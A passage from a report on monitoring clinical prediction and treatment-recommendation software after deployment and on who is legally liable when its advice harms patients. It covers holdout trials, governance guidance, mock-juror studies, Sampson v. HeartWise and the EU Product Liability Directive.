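3. To reduce overtreatment, the centre limits radiotherapy to patients with the better predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours.
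4. Radiotherapy, however, helps only against fast-growing tumours. Survival stays at 60 in the slow group and falls to 20 in the fast group.
5. The model still ranks the slow group above the fast group, and the gap between them has doubled. Its discrimination score rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although 20 more patients have died.

Discrimination rises when the new policy widens the gap between the two groups' outcomes and falls when it narrows that gap. Either change can be good or bad for patients, depending on who was treated before.

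| Before the model | With the model | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The first row describes an alert for a new preventive treatment, where a falling score is a good sign. A hospital that withdrew the model because its score had dropped would lose a tool that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also repeated the calculation for a range of plausible treatment effects. The scores of harmful models stayed the same or improved even when the treatment helped on average and its effect differed little between the groups.

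Few hospitals could use the table as a rule. Two in five women already took drug A before the breast cancer tool was introduced, so the hospital was treating some women but not all, and real models use many characteristics. The paper leaves those cases to later work. Its warning still holds without them, because one realistic counterexample is enough to show that a good score does not prove safety. The radiotherapy example is plausible, since doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

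### When calibration stays perfect

A calibration check would have revealed a problem with the radiotherapy policy, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But if the analyst attributes the gap to an outdated model and retrains it on the new patients, it will predict 20%, and the case for withholding radiotherapy will look stronger.

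The paper's second result concerns models that are well calibrated both before and after deployment. Such a model's prediction for each group equals the outcome rate under the old treatment and also the rate under the new one, so the two rates must be equal. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the change made no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

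That conclusion holds for the predicted outcome but not for everything a patient cares about. Suppose the breast cancer tool led oncologists to stop giving drug A to women whom the drug could not help. Recurrence would stay the same and the model would stay calibrated, but those women would avoid losing feeling in their fingers. In a model with many inputs, benefit to some patients could also cancel out harm to others with the same score. Calibration is never exact in practice, as the intensive-care example shows. A hospital should take stable calibration as a sign that the tool has probably not changed the predicted outcome much, and then ask what other benefit justifies paying for it.

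### What to record

*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates four events that hospital records often do not distinguish: the recommendation reaches the clinician's decision, the clinician forms an intention, the patient receives a treatment, and an outcome follows. A log entry showing that the software was running does not establish that any of these happened. If the software recommends drug A and the patient does not get it, the oncologist may have disagreed, the patient may have refused, or the pharmacy may not have had the drug. Even if the patient gets drug A, the oncologist may have planned to give it anyway, as the doctors in the kidney trial often had.

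For a tool that recommends treatment, a hospital needs at least the following.

| Measure | What to record | What a simple count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether the clinician read the advice, and her plan before and after | Agreement that the advice did not cause |
| Overrides | The reason, and an independent verdict on a sample | Whether the clinician was right |
| Treatment | The drug and dose received, and whether the patient finished the course | Refusals, shortages and early stopping |
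| Outcomes | Recurrence, survival and quality of life for all eligible patients | Decline in one group behind a steady average |
| Harms | Side effects of treatment, and illness that a withheld treatment could have prevented | Patients for whom the software recommended nothing |

The last row is easy to neglect. The hospital's safety reports will include a woman who has a bad reaction to drug A, but probably not one who relapses because the tool never suggested it. The log must therefore include every eligible patient, not only those for whom the tool made a recommendation.

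Reasons for overrides are more useful when someone reads them together. If 30 oncologists reject drug A because of kidney disease, the tool probably lacks an input. If they give "patient preference" as the reason 30 times, the threshold may be wrong for this hospital's patients, or the oncologists may be choosing that reason because it is first on the menu. Yang and colleagues point out that the same rate of agreement can have different consequences depending on whether the overrides involve high-risk or low-risk patients, so the hospital should also break the overrides down by predicted benefit.

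Data on ten-year recurrence come too late to protect patients, because the hospital will have replaced the software by then. Earlier measures, such as prescribing, admissions for side effects and recurrence within two years, can prompt an investigation but cannot prove that the software benefits patients.

Software built on a language model is also harder to monitor if a second model grades its answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that an update can change either the clinical system or the automated judge, so a falling grade might mean that the advice has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. Re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled can reveal a change in the judge. It cannot show that the judge still works on current patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases, including answers the judge rejected.

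### Comparing followed and overridden advice

Hospitals that keep such records can be misled if they compare patients whose doctors followed the software with patients whose doctors did not, because the two groups may differ in health. Suppose the software recommends drug A to 1,000 women, 200 of them frail, and the drug has no effect on survival. Within five years, 10% of the fit women and 30% of the frail women die, whatever their treatment. Oncologists notice frailty, which the software does not record, and override the advice more often for frail women. The death rate is therefore higher among women whose doctors overrode the advice, even though following it would not have improved their survival.

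| | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Fit women | 720 | 80 |
| Frail women | 80 | 120 |
| Deaths | 96 of 800 (12%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

A vendor could truthfully report that women whose oncologists overrode the software died almost twice as often, even though the drug had no effect and the difference came entirely from the oncologists correctly judging who was frail. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if doctors mostly override advice for patients who are doing well. Statistical adjustment cannot correct for frailty or any other factor missing from the records.

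### Random holdouts and staggered starts

The remedy is a random holdout, in which the software calculates a recommendation for every patient but hides it for a randomly chosen share of them. Doctors treat those patients as they would have without the software. The hospital then compares outcomes for all patients in the two groups, including those whose doctors saw the advice and rejected it.

A holdout would show which explanation of the 1,000 alerts is correct. If 30% of the patients whose alerts are withheld have the complication, the predictions were right and the alerts work. If 20% do, the model overestimates risk and the alerts achieve nothing. A small holdout gives an imprecise estimate, however. With 100 patients held out and 900 alerted, the estimate of a true difference of ten percentage points has a margin of error of more than nine points. Splitting the patients evenly reduces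 the margin to about five.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain why hospitals cannot always get the same answer by reweighting ordinary records. Reweighting uses untreated patients to represent similar treated ones, so it fails if a protocol gives drug A to every woman above 15%. The hospital could pause the treatment for everyone, but this would disrupt services and be hard to justify for a drug that works. A randomised control group avoids both problems. Chen and colleagues also propose using data from the treated group, by weighting those patients to resemble patients who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. This makes better use of a small trial, but the hospital still needs the randomised group to learn the weights.

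Hiding the software's advice from doctors for some patients raises an ethical objection, because those patients are worse off if the advice helps. The objection is strong only once a trial has shown benefit, since until then the hospital does not know which group is better off. A hospital can hide advice only for patients near the treatment threshold, for whom benefit and harm are nearly balanced, but it will then learn little about other patients. The software should still show urgent safety warnings, such as allergy alerts, for every patient.

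A hospital group can instead start the tool at different sites on random dates, as the cancer clinics did with the conversation prompts, and compare sites that have it with sites still waiting. This comparison accounts for changes over time, such as a new drug or a bad winter, but it ends when the last site starts. At each major update, the group can run another comparison by sending the new version to a random half of its sites first. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes.

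### What hospitals do and what guidance asks of them

Practice is well behind these designs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes common checks as manual, sporadic and based on average performance, which can hide decline in particular groups of patients. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, cite research finding that 61% of American hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias.

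The most influential American guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, companies and patient groups. They ask hospitals to validate tools regularly, assess relevant outcomes, keep a dashboard, and specify in vendor contracts who monitors what. They also ask hospitals to check tools that "inform or drive clinical decisions" more often than administrative ones, which puts versions 1 and 5 of the breast cancer tool in the same group. The guidance does not explain how a hospital could separate a tool's effect on outcomes from the effects of everything else that influences them.

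CHAI followed with eight governance playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the next week. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, monitoring is one of the certification's five areas, but the certification applies to hospitals and health systems, not their software. A hospital can therefore be certified without anyone having shown that the breast cancer tool helps patients.

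Other advice differs in emphasis. AMA's *Governance for AI* tells practices to track outcome measures and monitor every AI tool regardless of risk. *AI Governance*, from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), puts patient outcomes ahead of model performance, which is closer to what is needed for the self-fulfilling models. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) describes CHAI's risk tool, which rates software as lower risk on one of its scales if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, though such a review can be a mere formality.

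Cost is the main obstacle. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that thousands of organisations should each repeat the same work. They compare it with asking every hospital to assess each doctor's competence instead of relying on a state licence. A central laboratory could test the model once for everyone, but its tests would not include an individual hospital's 15% protocol or ticked box. Small hospitals could also share the work of monitoring outcomes. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that collects results for certain AI tools from many organisations and reports back to each.

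### Who hears the findings, and what stops the tool

Monitoring is useful only if its findings reach someone who can act on them. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend naming the people who review the results, manage updates and make the final safety decision, and reassigning those duties when staff leave. At Duke Health in North Carolina, the ordinary form for reporting safety incidents includes a flag for AI. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team work on flagged reports with the tool's named clinical and technical owners. Serious events go to the programme's leaders, and dashboards track problems by tool, site and severity.

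The oncologists using the breast cancer tool should see the results first, because they can change their practice the same day. The developer needs the results to correct the model and warn other customers. The hospital's board should get regular reports, as Joint Commission and CHAI advise. They also suggest sending anonymised incidents to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects them in confidence, and using the FDA's reporting channels if the tool is a regulated device. Patients who may have had the wrong treatment should also be told while it can still be changed.

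Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to have safety thresholds and a plan for pausing the tool in place before launch. Deciding in advance matters because people who have bought and defended a product can usually find a reason to wait for more data before pausing it. The triggers below are a proposal for version 5, and each hospital would have to choose its own figures.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
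| The tool recommends a drug that a patient must not take | Switch off recommendations the same day and check earlier patients |
| The developer changes the model, or the laboratory changes a test the model uses | Rerun reference cases before anyone sees new advice |
| Predictions miss the observed rate in the holdout by more than the agreed margin | Recalibrate on the holdout, not on patients whose treatment the tool changed |
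| Specialists find that oncologists follow most of the wrong advice in a sample | Return to version 2, which shows the estimates without a recommendation |
| Patients with the advice do worse than the holdout by an agreed margin | Withdraw the tool and tell the developer |
| No benefit by an agreed date | Retire the tool |

A hospital should be willing to withdraw the tool on less certain evidence than a journal would require, since waiting for more exposes more patients to possible harm. But if it tests 20 measures a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about one false alarm a month, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. It is better to choose two or three measures as grounds for stopping the tool and use the rest to decide what to investigate.

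Switching the tool off is also risky if oncologists have come to depend on it. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend a substitute workflow. For the breast cancer clinic, this could be a printed guideline and a weekly meeting on difficult cases, provided the oncologists practise using both while the software still works.

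## Working out legal liability after harm

The breast cancer tool's advice may have harmed patients before a hospital switches the tool off. To get compensation, a patient has to fit her injury into an existing type of legal claim and prove every part of that claim against a particular defendant. Few of the rules were written for software, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about doctors, drugs and machines.

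### Three routes to compensation

The most familiar route is a negligence claim against the clinician. The patient must prove that the doctor, more likely than not, owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby injured her. The parties usually dispute the standard of care, and in the United States each side hires experts to testify about what a competent specialist would have done. Relying on software in good faith is not a defence by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, a review of American law, notes that courts have let patients sue practitioners who relied on an intake form whose questions did not cover a complete history.

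The hospital can be liable in two ways. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, in which case the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that she relied on this. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to check a tool, train its staff or install updates. In one review's hypothetical case, a hospital with mostly older patients buys a blood pressure algorithm developed on young, healthy people.

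Courts have been reluctant to hold hospitals liable for a product's design. In Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant that the treating doctor had selected. The court left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant. This reasoning protects a hospital less when the product is software, because the hospital usually chooses the software and the doctor has to use it.

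An injured patient would sue the developer under product liability law, which in principle does not require proof of carelessness. She must show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings injured her, and most American states also expect her to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. American courts have often declined to apply these rules to clinical software because they tend to see it as a service to a doctor who makes the decision.

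*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examines 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere. Patients struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not which design flaw had caused it. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court let a claim stand because the patient's side could point to an order screen that led doctors to believe they had scheduled care when they had not. A lawyer could show a jury a pre-ticked box for drug A just as easily, but would find it much harder to explain a flaw in a neural network's weights.

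American developers may also rely on the learned-intermediary doctrine, which allows the maker of a prescription drug or device to meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the developer of the breast cancer tool warned oncologists in the instructions that it overestimates risk in women over 70, the developer could argue that the oncologist was responsible for acting on that warning. The doctrine does not protect a developer whose warning was inadequate, and it is not normally a defense to a claim that the design was defective.

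The doctrine also assumes that the doctor can weigh the warning against what she knows about the patient. This is realistic for version 1, which shows only a risk. It is less realistic for version 5, which gives a single recommendation, if the screen hides the predicted benefit. Version 6 sends the order without review, so no doctor acts as an intermediary.

### How device status affects a claim

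Federal law stops states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from the federal ones. This can block a patient's lawsuit under state law, which lawyers call preemption. The extent of preemption depends on how the FDA reviewed the device. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked claims about a catheter that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it allowed claims about a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing device. Most AI devices have been cleared this way, so their makers have little protection from such lawsuits. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the separate De Novo route for new devices of low to moderate risk.

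A ranked list that meets the FDA's four criteria is not a device, so its developer cannot use this defence. The developer of a risk score that the FDA merely tolerates probably cannot use it either, because the agency never approved the score. A developer who adds drug B in smaller type to avoid FDA review therefore gives up whatever protection the strictest review would have brought. The hospital also cannot cite an FDA decision as evidence that it chose the tool carefully.

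Device status can also help the patient, because a court may find it easier to treat software as a product if the FDA already regulates it as one.

### Eight scenarios for a doctor who receives advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) asked when a doctor who receives AI advice would be liable under ordinary malpractice law. In their example, a doctor consults software about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a patient with ovarian cancer. The possible scenarios differ in whether the advice matches the standard of care, whether it is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

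| AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | The patient | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Comes to harm | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Comes to harm | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
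| Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects it | Comes to harm | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows it | Comes to harm | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |

In both "yes" rows, the doctor gave nonstandard care and the patient was harmed. The AI's recommendation doesn't change the answer. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion that the safest use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". That limits how much the software can improve treatment, because a doctor who uses it only to confirm standard care ignores it when it recommends something better. In the sixth row, the patient is harmed because her doctor ignored good advice, and she probably has no claim.

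Price and colleagues expected this to change as doctors adopt AI. They thought courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for nonstandard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice. In a 2025 interview with Medical Economics, Gerke still described confirmation as the safest use of AI.

The grid assumes one standard treatment. Competent oncologists could disagree about whether a benefit of five percentage points justifies giving drug A, and many courts accept a choice that a respectable minority of doctors would make. In such a case, neither giving nor withholding the drug breaches the standard of care, whatever the software recommended.

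The grid also applies only to software that recommends a treatment. An estimate, such as a 20% ten-year risk of recurrence, is neither standard nor nonstandard care. But if a guideline recommends drug A above a certain risk, the estimate determines which treatment counts as standard for this patient, and a wrong estimate can make the wrong treatment look standard.

### How mock jurors judge the doctor

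In an American trial, jurors often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and their judgments may differ from those in the grid. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version.

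Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability. After exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks, 1,356 participants remained. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts have no lay juries in these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

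| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The 2020 results contradict the grid. For the same dose, a doctor scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the score by only 0.68 points. Jurors like these would give a doctor some credit for following unorthodox advice, even when the patient came to harm.

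Tacconelli and colleagues found the same overall pattern in 2023, but among American adults the AI's agreement now raised reasonableness ratings by only 0.42 points. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. The clearest shared result was that every group rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. German physicians judged doctors most leniently, and the AI's support raised German adults' ratings the least.

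These ratings differ greatly from verdicts because participants heard no rival experts, did not deliberate with other jurors, and judged a single scenario about a dose, in which the hospital already used the AI routinely. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

Experiments on diagnosis show how rejecting software's advice can weaken a doctor's legal defense. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants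 how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

Whether the clinician forms a judgment before seeing the software's output also matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. When she had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in front of her, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had first read it without the AI. An oncologist who records a provisional plan before opening the software's recommendation might also be judged less harshly, although nobody seems to have tested this for treatment. None of these experiments tested a risk estimate on its own either.

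### Sampson v. HeartWise

The Alabama Supreme Court decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* on 26 May 2023. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic to have his heart checked because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic was run by Isaac Health, a company owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. Isaac Health used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise.

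The clinic's staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. HeartWise's staff entered them into the company's software, which labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to its built-in protocols. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the resulting report. It listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements and electrocardiogram as normal, but the electrocardiogram result was Saylor's own reading. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died.

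A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson in September. His mother, who was there, said he was told in substance that he had "a clean bill of health", apart from advice about his weight, exercise and tobacco. He collapsed and died 17 days later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, another congenital heart condition. His widow sued, and the trial judge ruled for every defendant without a trial.

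Under the licence, HeartWise was responsible for processing patient reports "to aid physician in patient care", while Isaac Health kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" and remained free to practise medicine as before. The Supreme Court decided each claim differently.

| Defendant | Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Negligence | Claim ended | Interpreting the tests and making the diagnosis were the doctors' job |
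| HeartWise | Fraud, over its advertising | Claim revived | There was evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Isaac Health | Fraud, over HeartWise's sign and brochure | Claim ended | Sampson had already arrived for his appointment when he saw them |
| Isaac Health, Nixon and Saylor | Negligence | Claim revived | They had never asked the trial judge to rule on this claim |

In the case in the last row, the court revived the claim on a point of procedure and did not consider whether the doctors had been careless. Mello and Guha instead write that the case could proceed because of an allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right answer themselves.

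The court did not hold that a licence like this one always protects a developer. It agreed that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols. The widow had alleged neither mistake and had no evidence of either. Her own cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their fifties. On appeal she argued that the programme's design was negligent, but her complaint had not included that claim. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

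The decision therefore settles very little about software that recommends a treatment. HeartWise's software mainly sorted test results, so it was closer to version 1 with cut-offs than to version 5. If the breast cancer tool recommends drug A whenever the predicted benefit exceeds four points, that rule is a protocol in the developer's software. Under the Alabama court's reasoning, the developer could be responsible for an inaccurate rule even if the licence leaves the final decision to doctors. Courts in other states need not follow that reasoning.

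A developer whose website offers to "find the women who need drug A" might have to defend that promise in court against a fraud claim, whatever its licence says about clinical judgement. The patient would still have to show that she relied on the promise, which is harder when a hospital bought the tool and she never saw the website.

No court appears to have decided a case in 2025 or 2026 about an injury from AI treatment advice. Tacconelli and colleagues cited the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason to use simulations. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

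### Moving the loss by contract

A disclaimer in a licence, such as "all treatment decisions belong to the clinician", is an agreement between the developer and the hospital. The patient never signed it, but it can still affect her claim because a court may use it to work out which tasks each party took on, as the Alabama court did.

An indemnity can change who pays after a court has divided the blame. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and holds the developer responsible for 70% and the hospital for 30%. If the hospital has promised to cover all the developer's losses, the hospital pays the full $1 million. If the developer has promised to cover all the hospital's losses, the developer pays it. The patient should receive the same amount either way, unless the party that owes the money cannot pay. Hospitals therefore have a reason to check the developer's insurance as well as the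 wording of the indemnity.

Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals can bargain for such terms because many AI companies are competing for their business. For version 1, the parties can define an output error by comparing predicted risks with observed ones. Version 5 needs a further definition because, if the predicted benefit is accurate but the threshold is too low, the developer may deny that "add drug A" was an error. The contract should specify who pays for a bad threshold and for harm to which a poor model and a poor hospital protocol both contributed.

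Some developers openly accept liability for injuries their software causes. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, does so and carries malpractice insurance. If a developer refuses to accept liability, a buyer can fairly ask why, though the refusal doesn't prove that the product is unsafe.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

European patients will find it easier to hold the developer liable. EU countries must put *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products covered. The directive treats the developer as the manufacturer, so a European patient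 can avoid the American argument over whether software is a product.

The patient must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A hospital's rule of giving drug A to every woman above 15% might count as such a use, especially if the developer's advertising encouraged it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers personal harm but not financial loss alone.

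The directive helps the patient with evidence in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for women of her age. The court must protect trade secrets.
- If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
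- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may exclude this defence. It cannot use its licence to escape liability to the patient, and it cannot pay the patient less because a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

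None of this makes it easier to sue a doctor or a hospital for using software badly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, then withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Later that month, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back. A patient who blames the hospital's 15% protocol must therefore prove fault under national law. The hospital could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the software, and changing a built-in treatment threshold might count as such a modification.

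### One injury, worked twice

Suppose an oncologist gives drug A to a 74-year-old woman, who develops permanent numbness in her fingers. A review finds that the model badly overestimates recurrence in women of her age. Her true ten-year risk was about 5% without the drug and 4% with it, and the national guideline recommends the drug only above 10%. The developer's unpublished tests had revealed the problem, and the hospital had never checked the tool on its older patients. The screen showed "Ten-year risk of recurrence: 20%" in version 1 and only "Add drug A" in version 5.

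She can probably prove that the drug caused the numbness, since few women develop it otherwise. The rest of her case depends on whom she sues.

| Defendant | What she must prove after "20%" | What she must prove after "Add drug A" |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | A competent oncologist would have doubted so high a figure for this patient | A competent oncologist would have found out the expected benefit before prescribing |
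| Hospital, for the oncologist's negligence | The oncologist was negligent, and was the hospital's employee or appeared to be | The same |
| Hospital, for its own negligence | A careful hospital would have tested the predictions in older women | A careful hospital would have tested the advice in older women and let doctors see the figures behind it |
| Developer, in the United States | The software is a product with a defective model or an inadequate warning, and the oncologist relied on the figure | The same, except that she must connect the injury to the advice and can also challenge the threshold |
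| Developer, under the EU directive | The software was less safe than people may expect, and the figure led to the prescription | The software was less safe than people may expect, and the advice led to the prescription |

If the software gave a risk of 20%, the oncologist has a good defence. The guideline recommends the drug at that risk, and she could not have discovered a calibration error from one patient. Her defence is much weaker if the tumour was so small that 20% should have surprised her. If the software instead recommended adding drug A, she has to explain why she prescribed a toxic drug without knowing how much it would help. A jury might still sympathise with her, because the mock jurors tended to approve of doctors who followed an AI. She cannot count on that sympathy unless lawmakers adopt the protection that the American Medical Association has proposed for physicians.

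The hospital's vicarious liability depends on whether the oncologist was negligent. The hospital's own negligence is easier to prove in version 5 if it bought a tool that does not show the figures a doctor needs to question the advice.

The change in output matters most for the developer. If the software displayed "20%", the developer can argue that it supplied a number and the oncologist made the treatment decision. The patient then needs the oncologist's notes or testimony to show that the number led to the drug. If the software displayed "Add drug A", the output included the treatment that injured her. The developer can still argue that the oncologist would have prescribed the drug anyway, just as doctors in the kidney trial often took the recommended action without seeing the recommendation. A provisional plan in the records could settle that dispute.

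The difference is even greater if the model was accurate and only the threshold was unreasonable. The patient would have almost no claim against the developer of version 1, which set no threshold, but she could argue in a claim against the developer of version 5 that the recommendation itself was the defect.

A patient who did not get the drug has a harder case under either version. Suppose the tool wrongly leads an oncologist not to prescribe drug A, and the cancer returns. Of 100 women like the tool's original patient, 22 relapse on standard treatment alone, and drug A would have prevented five of those recurrences. The chance that it would have prevented hers is 5 in 22, or about 23%, well short of the "more likely than not" standard. She could meet that standard only if the drug prevented more than half of all recurrences, although some American states award partial damages for a lost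 chance. A developer worried only about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to set the threshold for recommending drug A too high.
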